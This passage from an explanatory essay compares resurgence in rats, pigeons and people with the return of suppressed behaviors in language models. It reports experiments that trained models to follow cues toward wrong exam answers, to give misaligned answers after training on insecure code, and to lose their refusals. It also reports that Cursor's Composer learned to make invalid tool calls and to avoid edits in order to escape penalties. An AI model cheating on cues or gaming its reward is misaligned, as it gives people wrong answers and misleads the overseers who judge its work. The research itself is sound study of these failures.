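One result from that test looked like a relapse but had a different cause. Much later in training, the share of deleted rules rose again at the top level, where a rule joins the two halves of the text. The network had lost the ability to interpret the first half, so it often wrote second halves that didn't fit, and some of the resulting combinations matched a deleted rule by chance. The evidence for this is that impossible combinations, which no rule had ever allowed, became much more common at the same time. They served as a control, like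 the left key in Epstein's experiment.

Replacement behaviors can also survive after further training appears to have removed them. The models that Guo and colleagues trained largely kept their safety training after the 100 Alpaca examples had undone their refusals, and ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero. Even without more training, making the model begin its answer with an apology cut harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 refusal examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000.

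### Two models trained to misbehave

The training experiment closest to the rat procedure, by He and colleagues, includes all three stages and two versions of the third. They mainly used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and the smaller Qwen3-4B from Alibaba.

The first stage of training for the exam-cheating model used 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four-fifths of them included a cue pointing to a wrong option, in the form of grading code, metadata, an expert's claim or a system note. In the sample answers, the model noticed the cue partway through its reasoning, decided to follow it, continued as if it were solving the problem, and gave the cued answer. This training raised cue following from 26.1% to 70.3% in GPT-OSS and from 19.8% to 71.9% in Qwen.

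The second stage used 1,000 other questions with cues, and the researchers compared several ways to suppress the cheating:

- Supervised fine-tuning showed the model honest reasoning that led to the true answer.
- GRPO rewarded the model's own answers when they were right and penalized them when they followed the cue.
- Gradient ascent reversed ordinary training on 500 cheating examples, making them less probable, while training normally on questions without cues.
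- Prefix-SFT cut off a cheating answer at a random point, added a sentence of correction, and trained the model on the honest reasoning that followed.
- PEARL, the researchers' own method, was GRPO with extra starting points. The model sometimes had to continue from the middle of a cheating answer, and it earned the reward if it recovered and answered correctly.

Gradient ascent worked badly. GPT-OSS still followed the cue 44.7% of the time. Qwen followed it only 0.6% of the time, but it also answered only 0.7% of the questions with cues correctly, so the method had removed its ability to answer them along with the cheating. GRPO alone also failed on Qwen, leaving cheating at 74.8%. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, and when a model nearly always cheats, most of those answers earn the same reward. A short round of supervised training beforehand solved this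 and brought cheating down to 1.3%, but it also lowered accuracy.

Once suppression begins to work, the model rarely starts a cheating answer on its own, so ordinary GRPO rarely has one to correct. PEARL addresses this by having the model practice from halfway through a cheating answer. Leitenberg's explanation of resurgence, too little practice at the old behavior without reward, fits rats poorly but may fit models better. Such practice isn't enough by itself, though, because Prefix-SFT also provided it and did no better than plain supervised training. Learning from rewards on the model's own attempts to recover seems to matter too.

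### Retraining on the old behavior

In one version of the third stage, the researchers trained on the original cheating examples again. The table gives the cheating rates for GPT-OSS, along with the results of unrelated training.

| Suppression method | After suppression | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
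| Supervised | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | – |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Cheating returned under every method given enough retraining examples, most slowly after PEARL. In Qwen, however, supervised suppression held up better than PEARL after 2,000 examples. These figures can't show whether relearning was faster than the original learning, because the experiment didn't include the same retraining on the original model.

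It did make that comparison for a second kind of misbehavior. He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS on 6,000 programming answers with security holes, after which 29.5% of its answers to eight open questions were misaligned. No cue triggered the behavior, so they suppressed it with 500 general safety examples. They then trained both the suppressed models and the original model on the insecure code.

| Model | Misaligned answers before retraining | After 2,000 insecure examples | After 18,000 insecure examples |
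|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Suppressed by supervised training | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Suppressed by GRPO after supervised training | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Suppressed by PEARL after supervised training | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Suppressed by gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.3% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Suppressed by gradient ascent on misaligned answers | 32.1% | 12.7% | 23.1% |

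The models with a history of misalignment mostly became misaligned again more slowly than the original model first had, which is the opposite of rapid reacquisition. They may have been protected by the safety examples, which the original model never received. Isolating the effect of the history would require training the original model on the same safety examples before the insecure code.

The last row is odd because training on insecure code at first made that model less misaligned. Gradient ascent had damaged its ability to give coherent answers, and almost any normal training would have repaired some of the damage.

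PEARL's advantage came partly from generating more answers during training, up to three times as many per question as GRPO. When GRPO generated the same number in the insecure-code experiment, the difference was smaller, but PEARL still did better. After further training on 18,000 insecure examples, 1.5% of that GRPO model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.12% of PEARL's.

### Training on unrelated reasoning

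The other version of the third stage consisted of 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems, which trained neither behavior. It is the best available test of anything like resurgence in training.

In GPT-OSS, cheating roughly doubled whichever method had suppressed it, but the counts were small. The test had 200 questions, and only those the model answered correctly without a cue counted. Cheating rose from about 7 cases to about 12 with supervised suppression, and from about 2 to about 5 with PEARL. Each figure is an average over three runs, which makes the rise more believable, but it is still modest.

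The inner-product account would predict a similar proportional rise in each model if the reasoning examples added about the same amount to the log probability of following a cue each time. This similarity is not evidence that the rise depended on how the replacement had been trained. Perhaps solving problems step by step makes a model attend more to everything in the prompt, including cues.

Qwen's results varied more. Cheating hardly changed in the model suppressed with supervised training, going from 3.9% to 4.5%, and rose from 1.6% to 4.0% in the PEARL model. In the model that GRPO had failed to fix, it fell from 74.8% to 5.2%. That model's accuracy on questions without cues doubled, from 25.1% to 50.8%, so the unrelated training had evidently repaired a broken model. This case is extreme, but it shows that the same third stage can increase an old behavior in one model and sharply reduce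 it in another.

The broadly misaligned model did not relapse. After further training on the reasoning examples, misaligned answers fell from 3.62% to 0.88% in the version suppressed by supervised training. In the versions suppressed by GRPO and PEARL, the rate started below 1% and stayed there, changing by about one answer in 800.

A tendency to drift back toward the original model would explain much of this pattern. The original GPT-OSS already tended to use hints, so drifting back would increase cheating. It gave misaligned answers only 1.5% of the time, so drifting back wouldn't revive the misalignment that insecure code had produced. Resurgence should revive both behaviors, since both were trained and then suppressed. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers only two behaviors and they also differ in other ways.

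### A pull toward pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed a theory of such a drift. Alignment, in their usage, is the later training that makes a model safe and helpful. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. A model that has to compress several datasets with limited capacity gives priority to the largest, and pretraining data vastly outweighs alignment data. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end:

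F ∝ |D_i| × ΔD_KL

F is the force of a disturbance, such as a little further training. |D_i| is the size of dataset i, which acts as the stiffness of its spring, and ΔD_KL is how far the model's output moves away from that dataset. The force is the same on every spring, so the output moves furthest from the smallest dataset. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the disturbance moves the model about 1,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data. The theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data and a model that compresses all the datasets together. Developers actually train on one dataset after another, so the ratio is better treated as a rough guide.

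The experiments tested two predictions. The first was that training a model back toward an earlier version of itself is easier than training it forward toward a later one. The researchers saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. The training loss was lower going back in all 27 comparisons, although some of the differences were tiny. The earlier versions' answers may also have been easier to predict, which would by itself lower the loss in that direction.

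To test the second prediction, a rebound, researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the initial training started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The idea, as *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains it, is that deeper alignment moves a model further from its stable pretrained state, which creates a stronger force back toward that state.

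If this held generally, extra training of a replacement behavior could backfire, whereas in rats it makes little difference. But the third stage of these tests trained the opposite behavior directly, so the rebound is evidence of reacquisition. The tests don't show what happens after unrelated training.

The theory also differs from resurgence in which behavior it predicts. In resurgence, a rat goes back to pressing a particular lever that once produced a reward. The theory predicts that a model will be pulled toward the behavior with the most data behind it, whether or not anyone ever rewarded and then suppressed that behavior. If developers accidentally trained a habit into the model during fine-tuning, a pull toward pretraining would tend to remove it.

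A later reply, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), suggests that training history matters as well. The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on one dataset and then reversed the effect until its behavior scored the same as before. The model still gave the first dataset a higher probability than the original model did, and more first-stage training generally left a larger trace. A pull toward pretraining is compatible with such a trace but doesn't explain it by itself. Two models can thus behave alike but retain different traces of their training, which any form of resurgence would require.

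### The missing comparisons

He and colleagues set out to compare suppression methods, and their design lacks several comparisons that a test of resurgence would need. Such a test on the cheating model would have at least four groups.

| Group | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test group | Cheating | Honest reasoning | Unrelated material |
| Continued replacement | Cheating | Honest reasoning | More honest reasoning |
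| No history of cheating | None | Honest reasoning | Unrelated material |
| Original model | None | None | Unrelated material |

The group that continues honest reasoning would show whether cheating rises because the replacement training has stopped, rather than because of further training of any kind. The group with no history of cheating would show whether the earlier training on cheating matters. The original model would show how the unrelated material affects an ordinary tendency to follow hints. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* included the original model, and that comparison did not support the apparent relapse in Gemma.

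Every group would also need a comparison behavior that no stage had trained, such as a preference for the longest option. If that preference rose as much as cheating did, the third stage would have disturbed the model generally. Guo and colleagues made a related comparison with two other skills, which the same 100 Alpaca examples damaged much less than refusal. For example, Llama's accuracy on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%. But training had built up those skills, so the comparison shows that refusal is fragile but doesn't show that a suppressed behavior is especially likely to return.

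The third stage should also use several kinds of unrelated material. If cheating rose after some and fell after others, depending on their gradients, the inner-product account would be enough to explain the results. If cheating rose after all of them, and only in models that had once learned to cheat, the results would be much harder to explain without something like resurgence. Even then, the design would only stop training the honest behavior. In resurgence, the rat is still pressing the new lever when it stops being rewarded. To reproduce that, the model would have to keep learning from the rewards for its own actions as the honest behavior stopped being rewarded.

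## Reinforcement learning that continues during use

The exam model could instead keep learning after release through online reinforcement learning. A program would grade every answer the model gives to real users, and a training run would use the grades to adjust the weights a few times a day. This setup is the closest match to the rat because the weights carry the effects of past rewards, the grades show when honest work has stopped succeeding, and the updates change the model's behavior in response.

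Even so, the model may not go back to copying hints. Whether it does depends on the learning rule, the formula that turns rewards into changes in behavior. The calculations below apply several rules to the same event, in which honest answers stop earning rewards and nothing else earns any.

### A rule that stores a value for each action

A simple learner keeps an estimate of how much reward each action brings. After each attempt, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

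V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the action's estimated value, r is the reward it just produced, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The learner then chooses its next action using the softmax rule, which language models also use to turn scores into probabilities. Each action's probability is proportional to exp(V / T), where T is the temperature.

Suppose a model used to earn a reward of 1 for copying hints, the target behavior. After that reward ended, repeated failures lowered the value of copying to 0.3. It stopped falling there because the model had almost stopped copying, and an action's value changes only when the model takes that action. Honest work, the replacement behavior, has a value of 1.0, and a third action that has never earned anything has a value of 0. The temperature is 0.2.

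| Action | Honest work still pays | Its value has fallen to 0.3 | All values have fallen to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying hints (target) | 2.9% | 45.0% | 33.3% |
| Honest work (replacement) | 96.4% | 45.0% | 33.3% |
| Third action | 0.6% | 10.0% | 33.3% |

The target rises from 2.9% to 45% although its own value hasn't changed, which is the effect that Shahan and Craig propose for rats.

The 45% figure assumes that the model never copies a hint while honest work is losing its value. If α is 0.1, that takes 12 failures, and the model will probably copy a few times along the way. Copying fails too, so the target's value also drops. On average, the target's probability peaks at roughly 37%, then declines to a third as more attempts fail. It doesn't fall close to zero because this learner always has to choose one of three actions, even when all are worth nothing, whereas a rat can leave both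 levers alone.

The third action, like the target, becomes about 15 times as common from the first column to the second. The target's lead over the third action, about 4.5 to 1, is the effect of past reward and comes entirely from the leftover value of 0.3. If the earlier failures had reduced that value to zero, copying would have risen only as much as an action that had never been rewarded.

The running averages in the earlier lever example produced no resurgence because both halved after every session without food. Here, only the action the model takes loses value. The choice rule also matters because softmax depends on the difference between two values, not their ratio. If the values of copying and honest work both halved, copying would still rise, to about 14%. But the third action would rise tenfold, so the change would look more like general agitation than the return of one old habit.

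Language models don't usually learn this way. Their training mostly adjusts the probabilities of their outputs directly. Some programs built around the models, such as Wang and colleagues' memory system, do keep running scores of this kind.

### A rule that compares answers with each other

GRPO, one of the methods that He and colleagues used to suppress hint copying, scores each answer relative to a group of answers to the same question, so if every answer fails, the rewards don't change the weights. Honest work could fail 500 times in a row this way, and the model would keep doing it just as often. On these questions, the model therefore behaves as if its weights were frozen, even though training can change them.

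This happens often in ordinary training. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models were trained on mathematics problems, 28% to 45% of training batches gave no usable signal, because the answers in each group were all right or all wrong. Across 245 training runs, the share of such groups early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The lack of signal would protect a suppressed model from resurgence, although developers see it as a defect.

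The protection doesn't come from a quirk of GRPO. Both GRPO and simpler methods estimate the policy gradient, the direction in which to move the weights to earn more reward:

∇J = E[∇log π(a | s) · R]

J is the average reward, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, R is the reward, and E is an average over the model's own actions. If R is the same for every action, it can be taken outside the average, leaving the average of ∇log π, which is always zero because the probabilities add up to 1. So if every action fails, the average update is zero whether failure scores 0 or −1, because a nonzero average update requires some actions to score higher than others.

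Small changes to the rule can weaken this protection. He, Sun and colleagues propose adding imaginary rewards to a group whose real rewards are all equal, so that the model can still learn from it. If four answers have failed and the program adds four imaginary rewards between 0.025 and 0.1, each real answer gets an advantage of about −0.85. Training then makes the answers the model has just tried less likely. When every answer fails equally, these changes should roughly cancel out over many groups, but they would add random movement to a policy that plain GRPO would leave unchanged.

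GRPO is also insensitive to the size of a cut in reward, which matters a great deal in animals. If the reward for a right answer drops from 1 to 0.1 while wrong answers still earn 0, the average and standard deviation of the rewards both shrink tenfold, so the advantages stay the same.

If copying hints still earns a reward, training can strengthen the old habit again. Suppose the model copies in 1% of its answers, training uses groups of eight, and honest work always fails. About 8% of the groups will contain at least one copied answer. If one copied answer earns 1 and the other seven answers earn 0, the copied answer's advantage is about +2.65, which strongly reinforces copying. This is reacquisition, since the target behavior is earning rewards again. It is probably a greater danger in practice than resurgence, because cheating often still works when, for example, a programming test is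 impossible to pass honestly.

### A penalty for leaving an earlier version

Many developers add a second term to the training objective that penalizes moving away from a reference policy. *ExTra* (2026), a paper on training language models, shows that when all the rewards in a GRPO group are equal, only this penalty remains, and it moves the model back toward the reference.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why developers use it. A reward usually measures only roughly what they want, and a model that moves far from its starting point may find answers that score well for the wrong reasons, such as a wrong answer formatted in a way that confuses an automatic grader. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.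 Training then maximizes:

Σ p(a) r(a) − β Σ p(a) log(p(a) / p_ref(a))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the divergence between the current policy p and the reference policy p_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the best possible policy for this objective step by step. Raising the probability of output a slightly changes the objective by r(a) − β(log(p(a) / p_ref(a)) + 1). At the optimum, this quantity must be the same for every output, since otherwise training could gain by moving a little probability from one output to another. So log(p(a) / p_ref(a)) must equal r(a) / β plus a constant, which gives:

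p*(a) = p_ref(a) exp(r(a) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and to work on control theory from the 2000s, and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Suppose the reference policy copies hints 60% of the time, works honestly 10% of the time and does something else 30% of the time, and β is 0.1. If honest work gets a reward of 0.5 and all other behavior gets 0, the formula multiplies the weight of honest work by exp(5), or about 148. The weights are then 14.8 for honest work, 0.6 for copying and 0.3 for something else, so copying falls to 0.6 / 15.7, or 3.8%. The table shows how the optimum changes if the reward for honest work is smaller.

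| Reward for honest work | Copying hints (target) | Honest work (replacement) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 94.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.25 | 28.3% | 57.5% | 14.2% |
| 0.1 | 51.2% | 23.2% | 25.6% |
| 0 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |

Ending the reward returns the optimum to the reference, where copying is again at 60%. As in animals, a larger cut in reward brings back more of the old behavior, but the course over time is different. A rat soon stops pressing the old lever because pressing it earns nothing. Here no action earns anything, including copying hints, so the optimum stays at 60% for as long as training continues.

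The formula describes only the end result of training, which a real run might take a long time to reach. The penalty also applies only to questions used in training. If the training data no longer contains exam questions, nothing directly moves the model's exam answers back toward the reference, although training on other material can still change them through shared weights.

### Which earlier version is the reference

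The 60% in this example comes entirely from the reference policy. If that policy is a version of the model saved after it had learned to copy hints, ending the reward restores a habit that past rewards created. This is reasonably analogous to resurgence, although the history is stored in the saved version rather than in anything the current model retains.

If the reference is the original model, which had never trained on hints and copied them, say, 5% of the time, the optimal copying rate returns to 5% when the reward ends, however much copying was rewarded earlier. If developers instead save the suppressed model and use it as the reference, copying stays at 3.8%. Three models could therefore behave identically while honest work is rewarded, then copy at very different rates when that reward ends.

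The choice of reference model is easy to get wrong when the aim is to remove a bad habit. The reference is usually the model at the start of the training run, which still has the habit. PEARL, the method that He and colleagues devised, includes a penalty for departing from a reference model. While honest answers earn rewards, such a penalty only limits how far copying falls. If training continued after the rewards ended, the penalty would bring copying back.

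One remedy is to replace the reference with the current model from time to time. Ackermann and colleagues tested such resets and found that the reward stayed more accurate and the models improved more. In the example, a second round that rewarded only honest work would lower the optimum for copying from 3.8% to about 0.03%. If the reward then ended, the optimum would return only to 3.8%. But resets also let the model move further in the wrong direction if the reward is flawed.

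Ackermann and colleagues got even better results by dropping the reference penalty and discouraging steep gradients instead. This method doesn't pull the model toward an earlier version. When all actions earn the same reward, the gradient is zero, so the model doesn't change. They also report that several recent projects have dropped the reference penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards because it slows training. He, Sun and colleagues also set it to zero in their experiments. To find out whether a model could return to an old habit in this way, a developer therefore has to check the settings of the particular training run.

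Freezing the weights stops the return. The penalty is part of the training calculation, and the model doesn't use the reference policy to answer questions. If developers freeze the weights before the reward ends, copying stays at 3.8% on the same mix of questions. If they freeze them halfway through the return, when copying has reached 20%, it stays there. The same applies to the learner with stored values if those values are frozen too.

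### Simulated animals

Behavior analysts have run the resurgence procedure on simulated animals that learn by yet another rule. The rule comes from McDowell's 2004 evolutionary theory of behavior dynamics, which treats an animal's possible actions as a population that evolves. According to Emory University, each behavior is a string of ten 0s and 1s that stands for a number from 0 to 1,023. In one example, the numbers from 471 to 511 count as operating one lever, those from 512 to 552 as operating another, and the rest as everything else an animal might do.

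At each moment, the program randomly picks and performs one behavior from a population of 100. If the behavior earns a reward, the program breeds the next generation mainly from behaviors whose numbers are close to its own. Otherwise, it picks the parents at random. Each child takes each of its ten digits from one parent or the other with equal probability, and then a few digits flip by chance. The program stores no action values and no dated record of rewards.

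Falligant, Hagopian and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Resurgence and Repetition with the Evolutionary Theory of Behavior Dynamics*, put 30 of these artificial organisms through the three phases six times each. The old behavior came back in 156 of the 180 runs, or 86.7%. Redner and colleagues had found resurgence in 87.5% of runs with four pigeons, also tested six times each. The match is impressive but partly lucky, because with only 24 runs, the pigeons' true rate could easily have been anywhere from about 70% to 95%. One of the main findings from the pigeons was that resurgence generally grew with repetition, which it generally didn't do in the artificial organisms.

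Other results match animal behavior well. *Modeling resurgence with an evolutionary theory of behavior dynamics* (2022) reports that the organisms returned to the old behavior more after larger cuts in the rate or size of the replacement's reward. Klapes, Falligant and Hagopian (2023), in *Modeling and quantifying resurgence in the Evolutionary Theory of Behavior Dynamics*, fitted two choice models to the organisms' behavior, and a version of RaC2 described it best. But the organisms never compute the values in the RaC2 equations, so a good fit doesn't show that an animal or an AI model computes them.

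It is also uncertain how much of the simulated resurgence comes from past rewards. When rewards stop, the program breeds from random parents, and the population gradually becomes less concentrated on the replacement behavior. In Emory's example, each lever covers 41 of the 1,024 possible numbers, so a random population would operate the old lever about 4% of the time. If the replacement had pushed the old behavior below 4%, ending all rewards would make the old behavior more common even if it had never been rewarded. A third range of 41 numbers with no history of reward would serve as a control, like the left key in Epstein's experiment.

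Still, the simulations show that a fairly simple program can produce something like resurgence without being designed to. The result depends heavily on the learning rule, since a run of failures makes this population drift but does not change a GRPO model.

### Products that learn from their users

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published accounts of two products whose model weights it updates using data on what users do. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day and that Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept and reject. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions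 than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Jain illustrates the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward by making a suggestion only when users have at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors.

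Unlike the exam model, Tab has a better option when every suggestion fails, which is to show nothing. Suppose Tab used to make suggestions in an old style that Cursor has since trained out. It now uses a new style 90% of the time and the old one 3% of the time, and shows nothing the other 7%. Then users start rejecting every suggestion. In a simple version of the policy-gradient rule, with one adjustable score for each option, the old style first rises to about 5% because it gains some of the probability that the new style loses. It then falls toward zero as the model learns to show nothing. This looks a lot like resurgence in a rat. But any other style that started at 3% would rise just as much, even if users had never accepted it, so the effect again isn't specifically due to past reward.

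The second product is Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes its training. Cursor collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It then updates all the weights and tests the new version for serious declines before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours. In comparisons run with real users, the method increased how often Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced how often users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

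Most of Composer's training still takes place before release. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, with several attempts at each task and a Kullback–Leibler penalty. Training with these features could leave a habit suppressed or bring it back, depending on the strength of the penalty and the choice of reference policy.

Composer also shows what can happen when good behavior stops being rewarded in a system that keeps learning. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, that is, a badly formed request to read a file or run a command. On tasks where it was likely to fail, the model learned to make invalid calls to avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because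 it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. Neither case is resurgence, since the rewards at the time favored these behaviors. They show that when good behavior stops being rewarded, a model may learn a new behavior instead of returning to an old one.

Most AI products don't learn like this. Jain wrote in September 2025 that most other providers train on fixed datasets or use paid raters, and release a new model every few months. Such a company may well train on logs of its users' conversations, but the released model's weights stay the same until the next version. The logged answers also come from an older model than the one being trained. If a replacement behavior starts to fail in March and the next version is released in June, any return of an old habit will show up as a sudden difference between the two versions,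 mixed with the effects of all the other changes in training.

Even Cursor's models are frozen between updates. A programmer who rejects ten suggestions in ten minutes is probably still using the same weights at the end, so those rejections can affect the eleventh suggestion only if they appear in the model's input. The next update combines them with the reactions of many other users. If resurgence occurred through the weights, it would appear across successive versions of the model, in everyone's sessions at once, and Cursor's tests might catch it before release. A rat learns from its own experience, and nobody checks what it has learned before it presses the lever again.

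Cursor's records could support a better test than any of the simulations. Broken tool calls once helped the model avoid a bad score, and training suppressed them after Cursor started counting them as failures, so they fully qualify as a target behavior. If ordinary tool calls later failed more often for an outside reason, such as a faulty software update, Cursor could check whether deliberate broken calls increased over the following versions. It would also have to track, for comparison, another kind of error that had never helped the model avoid a bad score.

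## Penalties and replacement behaviors in animal experiments

Resurgence alone can't show that rewarding a replacement behavior is better than penalizing the unwanted one, because resurgence is a relapse that follows replacement training. To compare the two methods, researchers have to use penalties on the same kind of behavior and see what happens afterward.

### How often the old behavior returns in treatment

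The 76% figure that Romani cites comes from *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* (Briggs, Fisher and colleagues, 2018), a review of the records of 20 patients aged 2 to 19. The patients had learned to ask for what they wanted, such as an iPad or a break from instructions, and therapists had stopped rewarding their destructive behavior. The therapists then thinned the rewards, which means they rewarded requests less often, for a shorter time or with something less attractive. Thinning makes the treatment practical for parents. A few patients went through the process more than once because their behavior had more than one cause.

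Destructive behavior increased at least once in 19 of 25 such courses of thinning (76%). It increased after 47 of the 111 individual reductions in reward (42%).

Both figures depend on a generous definition of an increase. Briggs and colleagues counted one if the behavior was more frequent in any of the first three sessions after a reduction than in each of the last five before it. If a child's behavior only fluctuated around a constant level, the highest of the eight rates would fall in the three sessions after the reduction 3/8 of the time, or 37.5%, which isn't far below 42%. The real chance rate was probably lower, since sessions with no destructive behavior would tie, and ties didn't count. The size of the increases is better evidence. Where the behavior increased, its peak went from an average of 13% of the rate before treatment to 66%, although selecting only these cases exaggerates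 the contrast somewhat. After eight of the reductions, the behavior was at least as frequent as before treatment.

The increases were temporary in every case, but the therapists were trained and kept withholding the reward. A parent who gives in during an outburst rewards it, which can turn a short relapse into reacquisition. Briggs and colleagues suggest that researchers might investigate penalties as one way to prevent resurgence, and a few laboratories had already tried them.

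### Adding a penalty to replacement training

In the simplest test, two groups get the same replacement training, but only one is penalized for the target behavior. *Resurgence of Two-Response Sequences Punished by Point-Loss Response Cost in Humans* (Okouchi, 2015) describes two such experiments with rats and reports a third with students. *Effects of punishing target response during extinction on resurgence and renewal* (Kuroda, Gilroy and colleagues, 2020) reports one with zebrafish. In all four experiments, the target stopped earning rewards when the penalty began, and the penalty ended when the replacement stopped earning rewards. The test therefore measured only the effects that lasted after the penalty ended.

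| Experiment | Subjects | Penalty for the target | Resurgence compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawson and Leitenberg, 1973 | Rats | Half-second shock of 0.25 milliamperes | About the same |
| Kestner and coworkers, 2015 | Rats | Half-second shock of 0.6 milliamperes | Less: in one of five rats, against four of five |
| Okouchi | Students | Loss of 100 points | About the same |
| Kuroda and colleagues | Zebrafish | Electric shock | Less |

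The two rat experiments had conflicting results. In a master's thesis with the same title as the later article, *The Effects of Punishment on Resurgence in Laboratory Rats*, Kestner (2011) concluded that a penalty can reduce resurgence and sometimes eliminate it. But the 2015 result comes from only ten rats. If the penalty made no difference and five of the ten were going to relapse anyway, chance would split those five between the groups at least this unevenly about one time in five.

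There may also be a real difference between the experiments. Kestner's group suggested several possible explanations, including the length of the test, which lasted 5 sessions in their experiment and 15 in the older one. Okouchi considers that explanation unlikely because the students relapsed within one or two 10-minute sessions. The strength of the shock remains a possible explanation. The 1973 shock was weaker by either set of figures in Okouchi's article, which is inconsistent about the exact currents. The similarity of the two behaviors may also matter. The 1973 rats switched from one lever to another, while Kestner's switched from pressing a lever to poking their noses into a hole. However, pigeons in an experiment without penalties showed more resurgence when the two behaviors were different.

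Okouchi's own experiment has a control that the two rat experiments lacked. Its 24 students saw eight squares on a touch screen and could earn 100 points, worth 5 yen, by touching two particular squares in the right order. Only half of the students ever earned points for the target sequence. All of them then earned points for a different sequence, while half of each group lost 100 points every time they used the target sequence. In the last phase, neither sequence had any effect.

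Eleven of the twelve students who had once earned points for the target had stopped using it by the end of treatment, and all eleven used it again in the test. All ten students who had never earned anything for the target and were not using it by the end of treatment also used it in the test. Without this second group, the target's return would have looked like proof of resurgence in every student. Past reward clearly raised the rate at which students used the target, but the penalty had no significant effect on that rate.

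The penalty did make a difference earlier, in the first session of treatment, when the penalized students used the old sequence much less than those who merely stopped earning points for it. By the last session, both groups had almost stopped using it. The penalty may have had no lasting effect because students in the penalized groups gave up the old sequence so quickly that they lost points only 1 to 20 times each.

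### Penalties of different sizes

The best evidence on this question comes from *A parametric manipulation and meta-analysis of target-response punishment on resurgence* (Martinez-Perez, Ritchey and colleagues, 2024, *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*), in which people lost different amounts of money. Participants, recruited online, earned points they could exchange for cash. In the first phase, each reward for the target behavior was worth 100 points. In the second, the target behavior earned nothing, the replacement behavior earned points, and participants lost 1, 100, 320 or 1,000 points for each target response, depending on their group. In the third, neither behavior earned anything.

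The smallest loss, 1 point, was 1% of a single reward and barely a penalty. The largest, 1,000 points, equaled ten rewards. Between 100 and 1,000 points, each loss was a little over three times the previous one. If penalties weaken the tendency to relapse, resurgence should have been greatest after 1-point losses and decreased as the losses grew.

Larger losses reduced the target behavior more during treatment, but the size of the loss did not affect resurgence in the later test.

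This is more informative than a single comparison between a penalized and an unpenalized group, where equal relapse could simply mean that the penalty was too weak to matter. Here the same losses clearly mattered while they were in force, so the participants had noticed them and wanted to avoid them. The online setting is also unlikely to have hidden the effect. In *Evaluating Extinction, Renewal, and Resurgence of Operant Behavior in Humans*, Ritchey and colleagues (2021) describe earlier research in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks, showed extinction, renewal and resurgence.

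Martinez-Perez and colleagues then ran a meta-analysis, statistically combining their results with those of earlier experiments. It covered a range of species and penalties. Adding a penalty to replacement training reduced the target behavior during training but had no systematic effect on resurgence afterward.

Strong shocks might be an exception, reducing later resurgence even if weak shocks and lost points don't, which would explain Kestner's result. Losing ten rewards in an online task is probably mild compared with a 0.6-milliampere shock to a rat's feet. Confirming this would take an experiment that varies the strength of the shock across groups, as the online experiment varied the points lost. The human results are more relevant to the penalties a therapist would normally consider, such as a fine or the loss of a privilege, and they give little reason to expect protection against resurgence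 after the penalty ends.

The context account of resurgence is one explanation for why the size of the loss might not matter. A participant learns to avoid the target while each attempt loses points. In the test, the first attempt loses no points, whether earlier attempts lost 100 or 1,000. From then on, the participant is no longer in the situation where avoiding the target made sense.

### When the old behavior still pays

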